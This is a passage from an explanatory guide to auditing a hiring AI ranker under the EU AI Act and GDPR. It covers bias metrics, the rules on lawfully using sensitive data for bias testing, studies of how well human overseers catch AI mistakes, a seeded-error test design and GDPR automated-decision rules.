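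false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × q / (1 − q)

If both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates can match only if q is also the same, the ranker makes no false positives, or it finds no qualified candidates. A could raise the false positive rate for women to 10% by shortlisting 25 more unqualified women. Precision for women would then fall to 72%, and recruiters might learn to trust the ranker less when it recommends a woman.

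The selection-rate ratio in this example is again 0.75, so the same ratio can come from a ranker that unfairly marks women down or from one that finds qualified women and men equally well. Such a ratio is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor needs the other measures, and some confidence in the labels, to interpret it.

For a shortlist, there is a good argument for giving most weight to the true positive rate. A false negative can deprive a qualified person of a job, while a false positive usually means only that B holds an unnecessary interview. Selection rates still belong in the report, because a claim of indirect discrimination will probably start from them. A should record its choice of measure and its reasons before it sees the results, for the same reason that it should set an accuracy threshold in advance.

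### Small groups and combined traits

Some groups are too small for any of these calculations. If three of B's applicants mention a disability, their results may be worth reading one by one, but a percentage would mean little. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes checking whether the system supports assistive technologies, which requires no statistics. A ranker may treat disabled applicants fairly even though the form that supplies its data doesn't work with a screen reader.

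Comparisons by one trait can also conceal a disadvantage for people who combine two. Suppose that the ranker produces these results:

| | Domestic origin | Foreign origin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 216 of 900 (24%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) |
| Women | 216 of 900 (24%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 228 of 1,000 (22.8%) |

Overall, women are almost as likely to be shortlisted as men. The gap by origin is also fairly small, with 42 of 200 applicants of foreign origin (21%) shortlisted, compared with 24% of the others. But women of foreign origin are only half as likely to be shortlisted as women of domestic origin.

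The law handles such cases poorly. In *Parris* (2016), which concerned age and sexual orientation, the Court of Justice held that a rule cannot discriminate on two grounds combined under Directive 2000/78/EC if it does not discriminate on either ground alone. That judgment might make a claim harder for a woman in this example. A should still investigate the gap, since Article 10 also covers biases that harm fundamental rights in other ways, and national law may offer more protection.

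### Proxies and biased labels

A system that ranks CVs can still use information about sex after names and sex are removed. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* defines proxy information as data that correlate highly with protected characteristics. In a CV, this could be a women's football club, a postcode or a year of military service. An auditor can train a simple model to predict sex from the ranking system's inputs. If it succeeds, the inputs contain proxies, and the auditor can alter them one at a time to see which change the scores.

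A proxy can also be relevant to the job. Fluency in German correlates with national origin, but a call centre in Hamburg may need it. The auditor then has to apply the legal test of whether the requirement is appropriate and necessary. Requiring fluency would be much harder to justify for a warehouse job that involves little speaking.

Biased labels are more dangerous because they corrupt the tests as well as the ranker. In the example with 300 qualified women, recruiters decided who was qualified when they labelled the CVs. Suppose they overlooked another 100 qualified women, and the ranker, trained on similar decisions, overlooked them too. Its measured true positive rate for women would still be 180 out of 300, or 60%, but the real rate would be 180 out of 400, or 45%. The report would wrongly show that the ranker treated qualified men and women equally.

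Of the measures above, only those based on selection rates do not depend on such labels, which is the best reason to keep them although they are crude. A can also have part of the test set labelled by people who are not shown applicants' names or sex, or check the labels against later job performance. However, rejected applicants have no job performance to check, and managers' ratings can be biased as well.

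How much bias testing the AI Act requires is unsettled. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) studies three kinds of bias in data and proposes that developers record them in a "data bias profile". It also describes two questions that earlier research raised about the Act, namely which biases lead to discriminatory models and what evidence shows that a provider has tried hard enough to find them.

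Correcting a bias carries its own legal risk. A provider can usually fix wrong labels, add missing data or drop an unnecessary feature without treating any applicant differently because of a protected trait, but setting a lower pass mark for women treats applicants differently because of their sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented, and a lower pass mark goes further than that rule. An auditor who finds group-specific thresholds should ask for legal advice, even if the thresholds produce excellent fairness figures.

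### Obtaining sensitive data lawfully

To compare groups, A has to know which applicants belong to each one. It can test for sex and age bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules, because neither sex nor age is a special category of personal data. The special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, and the GDPR prohibits A from using such data unless an exception applies.

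Article 4a of the AI Act provides one. The European Union inserted it in 2026 to replace Article 10(5), and it already applies, so providers can prepare before the high-risk requirements begin. It lets the provider of a high-risk system use special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions as well as its other duties under data protection law:

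| Condition | What to check at A |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | A record of the alternatives A tried and what they missed |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Ethnic origin stored under codes, separately from names and out of reach of the sales team |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and duties of confidentiality | A list of authorised people that matches the access log |
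| (d) No transfer to other parties, or access by them | No copies at suppliers, customers or other companies in A's group |
| (e) Deletion once A has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first | A deletion date, and proof that it covered the backups |
| (f) Reasons in the GDPR records of processing | An explanation specific to this test of why A needed the data and why no other data would do |

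B meets the applicants and can ask them about their ethnic origin, but A builds the ranker and has to examine it for bias. Read literally, condition (d) prevents B from passing the answers to A if B collected them under Article 4a. It might also keep an outside auditor from seeing them. One solution is for A or the auditor to write the test, and for B to run it on its own computers and share only the totals for each group, leaving out groups so small that the totals could identify someone.

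Condition (e) requires A to delete the sensitive data, but A may need to defend its results years later, so it should keep the test code, the version number and the totals. It is less clear when A must delete the data if it finds no bias to correct. Setting a short retention period in advance would avoid this problem.

There are several alternatives to real applicants' sensitive data, and condition (a) obliges A to consider them first:

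- **Paired CVs:** A writes a set of fictional CVs and makes two versions of each, identical except for a name that suggests a different ethnic origin. Any consistent difference in scores comes from the name. The method needs no data about real people, but it misses proxies because both versions have the same schools, hobbies and career.
- **Synthetic data:** A program can generate artificial CVs that imitate the patterns in real ones. They are useful for groups with few members, but only if the program learned the right patterns, and checking that may require the real data.
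- **Volunteers:** A can pay people to supply their CVs and details for testing, with their explicit consent. Volunteers may differ from real applicants, and the consent has to meet the GDPR's standards.

Guessing ethnic origin from surnames does not avoid the rules on sensitive data, because a guess attached to an identifiable person is also sensitive data. The guesses will often be wrong, for instance for people who took a spouse's name.

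For many audits, testing with paired CVs and then with a small group of volunteers would be a sensible start. If these tests leave an important question open, A has the evidence it needs to show that using real applicants' data is strictly necessary. Standards will probably not help auditors much with that judgement. In June 2025, Davenport reported that the working group was not standardising the old Article 10(5), because it was a conditional permission and the committee did not know how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary". The new article keeps the same terms.

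### Extending the permission to deployers and other systems

Article 10(5) applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) also allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model, to use special categories of data to look for bias. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the same six conditions apply. Article 4a(2) does not create a duty to test, but providers of high-risk systems must still examine their data under Article 10.

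The European Union justifies the extension by arguing that bias can also come from a deployer's actions or from a system that is not high-risk. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and could shut some groups out of a service. The same reasoning applies to B. If B writes job adverts that put off older people, or sets a cut-off that A never tested, the effect will show up only in B's own figures.

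The main argument against the extension is that many more organisations may now collect information about people's health, religion and ethnic origin. Each new collection can leak, and a careless or dishonest firm could use "bias testing" as a pretext. A small employer is less likely than a software company to have staff who understand pseudonymisation.

Before the law changed, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that undetected bias may put people at greater risk than the use of their data in testing, and that no list of high-risk systems can cover every harmful one. They also asked for tighter wording, because the Commission's proposal had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems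 and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest.

The legislators followed much of this advice. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, the recitals give an example, and the sentence saying that there is no duty to test settles a doubt the authorities had raised about the word "may". The authorities also wanted to limit testing of other systems to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". Article 4a omits this condition, so a firm with a fairly harmless system has more room to argue that it qualifies. The EDPB and EDPS stressed that the first to supervise such processing would be data protection authorities, which may well read the article narrowly.

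On balance, the extension is justified for deployers such as B, which have the only complete record of who applied and what happened to them. It is harder to defend for low-risk systems, where the benefit of testing may not outweigh the danger of a leak. Its greatest weakness is that it depends on willingness to test, and an employer that suspects its shortlists are biased has some reason not to collect proof, because a claimant might later obtain it.

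According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), commentators have turned mainly to the GDPR to compensate for weak enforcement of equality law, but it cannot solve every problem of AI discrimination. If B followed Article 4a perfectly and found that its shortlists disadvantage disabled applicants, it could still break equality law by continuing to use those shortlists.

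### The draft standards on bias and data quality

Two European standards are meant to add detail to Article 10's requirements. The draft prEN 18283 covers bias, and prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of data sets, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June. The bias draft opened for public comment in October, and DIN, the German standards body, published it in November as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). It is still a draft, so following it gives A no presumption of conformity.

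According to Napolitano, the draft would require the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which is longer than the directives' list and includes social origin, language and property. The provider would have to choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set the acceptable error before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. Providers would have to test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes, such as who gets interviews.

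The draft also treats a system as acceptable only once tests have shown that it is, so a provider could no longer pass by testing too few people. In A's smaller sample, 24 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women were selected, which is not a significant difference under an ordinary test. If A had to show that the selection-rate ratio was at least 0.8, the same figures would fail, because the confidence interval extends down to 0.44.

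The draft's scope may leave out bias that a provider intended. According to DIN, it includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider that deliberately rewards uninterrupted careers might argue that the resulting disadvantage for mothers was part of its specification. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should count against that argument. Equality law would apply to B's use of the ranker in any case.

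Critics object to how the standards are made as well as to their content. *Standardised bias?* shares the wider doubts about leaving fundamental rights to standards bodies. The public also has little chance to follow the work, since confidentiality rules cover ongoing projects. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Napolitano adds that applicants will have no right to see the bias profile, which is shared only between the provider and the authorities.

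A can already use the bias profile as a template, since its steps are good practice whatever the final standard requires. B should ask for a copy in its contract with A, along with the number of people each result is based on. After the first few hundred applications, B should compare A's figures with its own shortlists.

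## Checking that human oversight works

Firm A's ranker will still make mistakes after it has been tested for accuracy and bias, and the AI Act relies partly on people to catch them. Article 14 requires A to design the ranker so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires employer B to provide those people. The 2026 amendment left both duties unchanged.

An auditor has to find out whether B's recruiters can correct the ranker and whether they actually do. The auditor can largely answer the first question by reading documents and looking at the software, but needs a test to answer the second.

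### What A builds in and what B supplies

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, A can build oversight measures into the ranker where technically feasible, leave them to B, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that shows which parts of a CV produced the score, while B might have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected CVs. A must identify the measures before it sells the ranker, so it cannot just tell customers to "ensure appropriate human review". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

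These measures must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

| Ability | How an auditor can check it in B's office |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the ranker's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Feed in a test batch in which every applicant gets the same score, and see whether anyone reports it |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | See whether the training includes real mistakes the ranker has made |
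| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Ask two recruiters separately to explain the same result |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override a recommendation and confirm that the applicant's status changes |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | Stop the ranker on a working day and watch what happens to that day's applications |

The questions Punzi and colleagues drew up are a good supplement for checking automation bias, such as whether the interface offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. Article 14 itself requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which is easier than resisting it.

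B's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". B may organise the work as it likes, provided it carries out the measures A has specified. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. Better evidence would be the reviewers' names, their training records, a written power to override the ranker and the hours B has set aside for the work.

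In 2026, the European Union softened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, so firms now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it. B could easily misread this as relaxing the separate duty to assign trained overseers, which still applies in full. B must also suspend the ranker if B has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so somebody needs the authority to do this in the middle of a recruitment drive.

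Remote biometric identification has an extra rule. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If the second person sees the first one's verdict before looking at the images, the two checks are hardly separate. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great harm in those areas, so an auditor should ask which law grants the exception and what check replaces the second person.

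### Approving, supervising and stopping

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" when they approve each decision and "on the loop" when they monitor the system and step in for exceptions. Having the power to stop the system is a third role, which can exist alongside either, and people in each role catch different mistakes.

Having a person approve each decision is credible if reviewers have few enough cases to read and can see more than the score. B's recruiters may meet this standard for the applicants they consider inviting. But if 300 people apply and a recruiter opens only the top ten CVs, nobody has reviewed the other 290. The ranker has in effect rejected them by itself, so the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may also apply. B could have recruiters read a random sample of the lower-ranked CVs.

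Supervising a stream of decisions works best when mistakes form a visible pattern and there is still time to reverse them. A supervisor might notice that the ranker has stopped shortlisting anyone for nursing jobs, but would probably miss a good nurse ranked 140th. Relying on the system to flag cases for review is also risky. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), which summarises guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits. The supervisor therefore needs to review random cases as well as the ones the ranker marks as uncertain.

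A stop button helps against sudden, obvious failures, such as an update that scrambles every score. It is a realistic safeguard only if someone is watching, has permission to use it and has another way to get the work done. If B has dismissed the staff who used to read CVs by hand, it may not be able to stop the ranker for long.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy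 still fell from 82% to 46%.

Other medical results vary widely. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly trusted their own judgment over the AI's.

The largest European experiment on hiring comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if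 the people they chose had performed well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

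Yet the professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice, though they were still influenced by some of the prejudice. Human resources staff using the generic AI chose applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average, against 59.1 for staff without AI and 64.8 for the AI's own choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues therefore call the main problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it too readily. The gain from following the AI may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate test set for their models, and adding up numbers is a poor proxy for performance in most jobs.

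A US experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs in 1,526 scenarios, each time choosing three of five candidates to interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured a racial group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so participants could follow the AI without choosing weaker candidates. People might resist more when the AI prefers a plainly weaker candidate.

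The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's:

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's suggestions | 0.79 |
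| Recruiters searching without the AI | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions and also searched for themselves | 0.85 |

Recruiters improved on the AI's list, and they did better still when they could look beyond it. The search screen also hid candidates' names, photos and gender. However, the recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed, and the ratio ignores qualifications. Even so, the study suggests that B should let its recruiters search all applicants instead of only approving a shortlist.

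How well people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the type of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the task's rules to spot. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves.

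### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Critics conclude from such results that requiring human oversight makes matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. On this view, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe, which gives the provider less reason to fix it, and the recruiter who clicked "approve" may take the blame.

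Better technology might not solve this. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that people come to trust accurate systems, which makes them less likely to notice when those systems fail. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

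Defenders reply that these experiments tested particular ways of organising oversight, and that firms can choose better ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that has to be designed like any other, and counts the overseer's software as part of that design. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) likewise says that effectiveness depends significantly on design and implementation, and calls for more formal and robust processes where the risk is high.

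The Act's wording also addresses part of the criticism. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. Article 9 requires A to reduce a risk through design first, so A cannot leave a known bias in the ranker and rely on B's recruiters to correct it.

The critics are right about untested oversight, because the experiments give no reason to assume that a person will catch a machine's mistakes. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure whether people catch them, although the defenders' case depends on that measurement. Walter (2023), writing for the German research institute ZEW, sensibly proposed that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. An auditor can apply this rule now, because the Act requires *effective* oversight and a test result is the most direct evidence of effectiveness.

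### A test with hidden errors

In a seeded-error test, the auditor hides known mistakes among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. For B's office, the steps could be:

1. Have an independent panel agree on the right recommendation for 600 test CVs.
2. Reverse 60 of those recommendations, using the kinds of mistake listed in A's risk file. Include suitable people the ranker would reject as well as unsuitable people it would invite.
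3. Set the pass marks.
4. Put the cases into the recruiters' normal queue, at their normal speed, and make sure that no test result affects a real applicant. The recruiters should know that B runs such tests, but not when.
5. Give the same CVs, without recommendations, to a similar group of recruiters.

Suppose the reviewers overturn 21 of the 60 wrong recommendations (35%) and 27 of the 540 sound ones (5%). They are seven times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a sound one, so they are not choosing at random. But they miss 39 of the 60 mistakes. The 95% interval for the share they catch runs from about 24% to 48%, so even at the upper end they catch less than half.

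The review also fails to reduce the total number of mistakes. It removes 21 but adds 27, so 66 of the 600 final decisions are wrong, compared with 60 if B had simply accepted every recommendation. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review reduces the total only when:

0.35 × e > 0.05 × (1 − e)

This is true when e is above 12.5%. For a more accurate ranker, these reviewers would add more mistakes than they removed.

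The review may still be useful, since wrongly rejecting a good applicant usually matters more than holding an unnecessary interview. The auditor should therefore report overturned invitations and overturned rejections separately.

The law sets no pass mark, so B has to set one based on the risks. If A assumed in its risk file that recruiters would catch at least half of the ranker's mistakes, B could require the lower end of the interval to reach 50%. With 60 hidden mistakes, the reviewers would have to catch at least 38. B could also require the upper end of the interval for wrongly overturned recommendations to stay below 10%. Here the reviewers fail the first test badly but pass the second, where the interval is about 3.5% to 7%. Catching half of the mistakes would be far too low a standard if a missed one could do serious harm.

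The overall figure may hide a difference between obvious and subtle mistakes. Suppose 20 of the hidden mistakes were obvious, such as a missing driving licence for a driving job, and the reviewers caught 15 of them. They would then have caught only six of the 40 subtle ones, such as a good foreign degree that the ranker undervalued. A test with only obvious mistakes would have shown a reassuring catch rate of 75%.

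The auditor should not use the same test to grade individual recruiters. If six people share the cases equally, each sees only ten mistakes, and someone who catches three could have a true detection rate from 11% to 60%. The interval for the whole office may also be too narrow, because it treats the 60 cases as independent even though the same few people reviewed them.

The group without recommendations helps to explain the result. If its members judge 48 of the 60 CVs correctly, the ranker's advice is probably leading recruiters into errors, and B could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion. If they judge only 22 correctly, the recruiters probably need better training or more information about the vacancy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends also comparing predictions with and without a rationale linked to the evidence, which would show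 A whether its explanations help.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two people each catch 35% of the mistakes independently, and either can overturn a recommendation, together they catch 1 − 0.65², or about 58%. They also wrongly overturn almost 10% of the sound recommendations. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same mistakes.

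A and B should not count this review as an adequate safeguard in their risk files until a test on new cases gives a better result. B can give the reviewers more time or authority, but A has to change the ranker if its screen hides information they need.

### Records that reveal oversight on paper

B cannot run such a test every week, but its ordinary records can show where review has become a formality.

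| Record | Warning sign | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Eight seconds for a four-page CV | Whether a longer look was a real check |
| Override rate | No overrides in 5,000 cases | Whether the overrides were right |
| Workload | 400 cases in six hours, or 54 seconds each | How carefully people used the time they had |
| Consequences for disagreeing | A bonus for speed, or a form and a manager's signature for every override | Informal pressure, which needs private interviews |

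Very short review times are strong evidence that no real review took place. Reviewers who take longer may be checking properly, but the time alone is only weak evidence of that. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). However, more time overall was associated with better accuracy in their statistical model, so cutting the time available still risks making reviews less accurate.

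Override rates are even easier to misread, because a rate that suggests healthy independence can consist mostly of wrong overrides. In the seeded test, B's reviewers overturned 48 of 600 recommendations (8%), and fewer than half of those overrides were correct. A higher rate isn't always better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to job-test results tended to get worse hires. The auditor should check a sample of overrides and compare them by group, since the Joint Research Centre's professionals partly used their discretion to favour applicants they already preferred.

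Small obstacles to disagreement deserve attention because they are easy to remove. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, B could ask for a short reason in both cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of staff who have speed targets. An auditor can compare the appraisals of recruiters who often disagree with the ranker with those of recruiters who rarely do, and ask each group what happened the last time they overruled it.

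## Meeting data protection law with the same evidence

Much of the evidence in an AI Act file is also useful under the GDPR, but an auditor can rarely carry over the conclusion. For example, records showing that employer B's recruiters never open low-ranked CVs point to weak oversight under the AI Act and, under the GDPR, to rejections being automated, which is lawful only in a few cases. In *EU AI Act*, a guide to where the two laws meet, Fazlioglu (2026) attributes the difference to their design, since the AI Act regulates the safety of products while the GDPR directly protects individuals' rights over their data.

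### Controllers, processors, providers and deployers

The GDPR's roles do not match the AI Act's one to one. Besides controllers, the GDPR regulates processors, which handle personal data for a controller under a contract and on the controller's instructions. Firm A can be a controller, a processor or neither, and still be the provider of the same ranker under the AI Act.

| Situation | AI Act | GDPR |
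|---|---|---|
| A trains the ranker on CVs it has collected | A is the provider | A is the controller |
| A runs the ranker on its own servers for B | A is the provider, B the deployer | B is the controller, A its processor |
| B runs the ranker itself, and A never sees a CV | A is the provider, B the deployer | B is the controller, and A has no role |
| A uses CVs from B's applicants to improve the ranker | A is the provider | A is a controller for this use |
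| A scores people in its own database and sells the scores | A is the provider and probably also a deployer | A is the controller for the scoring, each employer for its own recruitment |

Reusing customers' CVs probably causes the most trouble. A's contract may describe it as a processor, while another clause lets it use customer data to "improve the service". A's role depends on what it actually does with the CVs, and B needs its own legal basis for handing them over. An auditor should ask A's engineers which data went into the latest version, because this may not be clear from the contract.

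The GDPR also has a gap when A never sees a CV. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, but it does not apply to a software maker that processes no personal data. B therefore has to demand suitable features, such as automatic deletion, when it buys the ranker.

### What a data protection audit adds

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviews five years of supervising AI. Its observations cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. An AI Act file contains useful evidence on some of these subjects and almost none on others.

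| GDPR duty | Evidence to reuse | What the auditor still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Usually none | The ground in Article 6 that A or B relies on, and why it fits |
| Purpose limits | Records of where the training data came from and why someone first collected it | Whether training is compatible with that purpose |
| Minimisation | Tests with parts of the CV removed | A reason for each item that remains |
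| Accuracy | Error rates and complaints | A way for applicants to correct mistakes about themselves |
| Retention | Log settings | Deletion dates, and proof that deletion happened |
| Design and security | Security tests and access controls | B's own settings, such as who can see the scores |
| Applicants' rights | Logs and instructions for use | The privacy notice, and B's replies to real requests |

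Consent is a poor lawful basis for B, because an applicant who fears missing out on the job is not free to refuse. A private employer can more plausibly rely on its legitimate interests, or on steps taken at the applicant's request before a contract. A city council cannot rely on legitimate interests when it performs its public tasks, so it would normally need a basis in law. National employment law may add conditions for both employers.

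To rely on legitimate interests, B must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and applicants' interests and rights must not take precedence. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), restates these three conditions. Finding capable staff is plainly a legitimate interest, so most of the argument will be about the other two. The draft guidelines are directly relevant if A trained a generative model on profiles from the web. They recommend setting precise collection criteria, excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping, and validating the data before training.

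The auditor can reuse A's bias tests to check data minimisation. If the ranker performs just as well without home addresses, A has little reason to process them, whether or not they served as a proxy for ethnic origin.

Accuracy means different things in the AI Act and the GDPR. A system that ranks applicants and gets 92% of its labels right may satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, but the GDPR's accuracy principle protects each person from false data. If the software records ten years at a hospital as ten months, the applicant can have the error corrected, even if the system's overall accuracy is high.

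The AI Act sets minimum retention periods for logs and documentation, but the GDPR lets firms keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. To satisfy both laws, A can keep the totals and delete the CVs used to calculate them, as with sensitive data from bias tests.

To check whether B respects applicants' rights, an auditor can apply for a job under an agreed false name and then ask B for all the data it holds on that applicant. B normally has one month to reply. The score is personal data too, so a reply that contains only the CV is incomplete.

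### Personal data inside the model

After A deletes its training CVs, the ranker may still contain personal data. In that case, A would need a lawful basis to keep and use it. The EDPB dealt with this problem in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A can partly test this with the confidentiality attacks it must consider anyway under Article 15 of the AI Act. If the ranker includes a language model that A fine-tuned, A could add 200 invented CVs to the training data, each with a unique phrase, and then try to make the model repeat the phrases. If the attack recovers several, A can hardly call the model anonymous.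 If it recovers none, the 95% interval for the recovery rate still extends to about 2%, and a more skilful attacker might recover some.

The EDPB also accepts that legitimate interests can justify developing and using a model, subject to the same three conditions. People's reasonable expectations are relevant to the balance. For example, someone who applied to a bakery in 2019 might not expect their CV to be used to train software for banks.

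The consequences of unlawful training depend on what happens next:

- **The same firm keeps using the model:** An authority has to judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- **Another firm uses it:** That firm should first carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, looking for example at the source of the data and any ruling by an authority or court.
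- **The developer makes the model truly anonymous first:** The GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. It still applies to any new personal data, such as the CVs of B's applicants.

The second case matters most for A if it builds on another company's model, and for B as A's customer. According to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*, the EDPB has stressed that authorities can take action against deployers that skip this check. A supplier's promise that its data was lawful is therefore not enough on its own.

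The EDPB says authorities may take the data protection statement in A's declaration of conformity into account but need not treat it as conclusive. Its opinion is a sensible guide to what authorities will ask, but it leaves most answers to individual cases. It also does not cover automated decisions, sensitive data or DPIAs, the subjects B most needs help with.

### When a ranking counts as a decision

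Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Losing a chance at a job is a significant effect, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

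The Court's judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) weakened the defence most employers would raise, that a recruiter takes the decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the person's data, and argued that its customers took the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

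Unlike SCHUFA, which was a controller, A usually acts as B's processor, so B is responsible for the score and its consequences. A would be closer to SCHUFA's position if it sold scores from its own database.

The Court did not specify how strongly a customer must rely on a score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and an auditor can look for the same pattern at B. Suppose B has 300 applicants for each of 20 vacancies. It interviews 98 of the 200 applicants ranked in the top ten for their vacancy, but only two of the other 5,800. The recruiters made a real choice within the top ten, but almost all the other applicants were rejected because of their rank, so Article 22 probably applies to their rejections.

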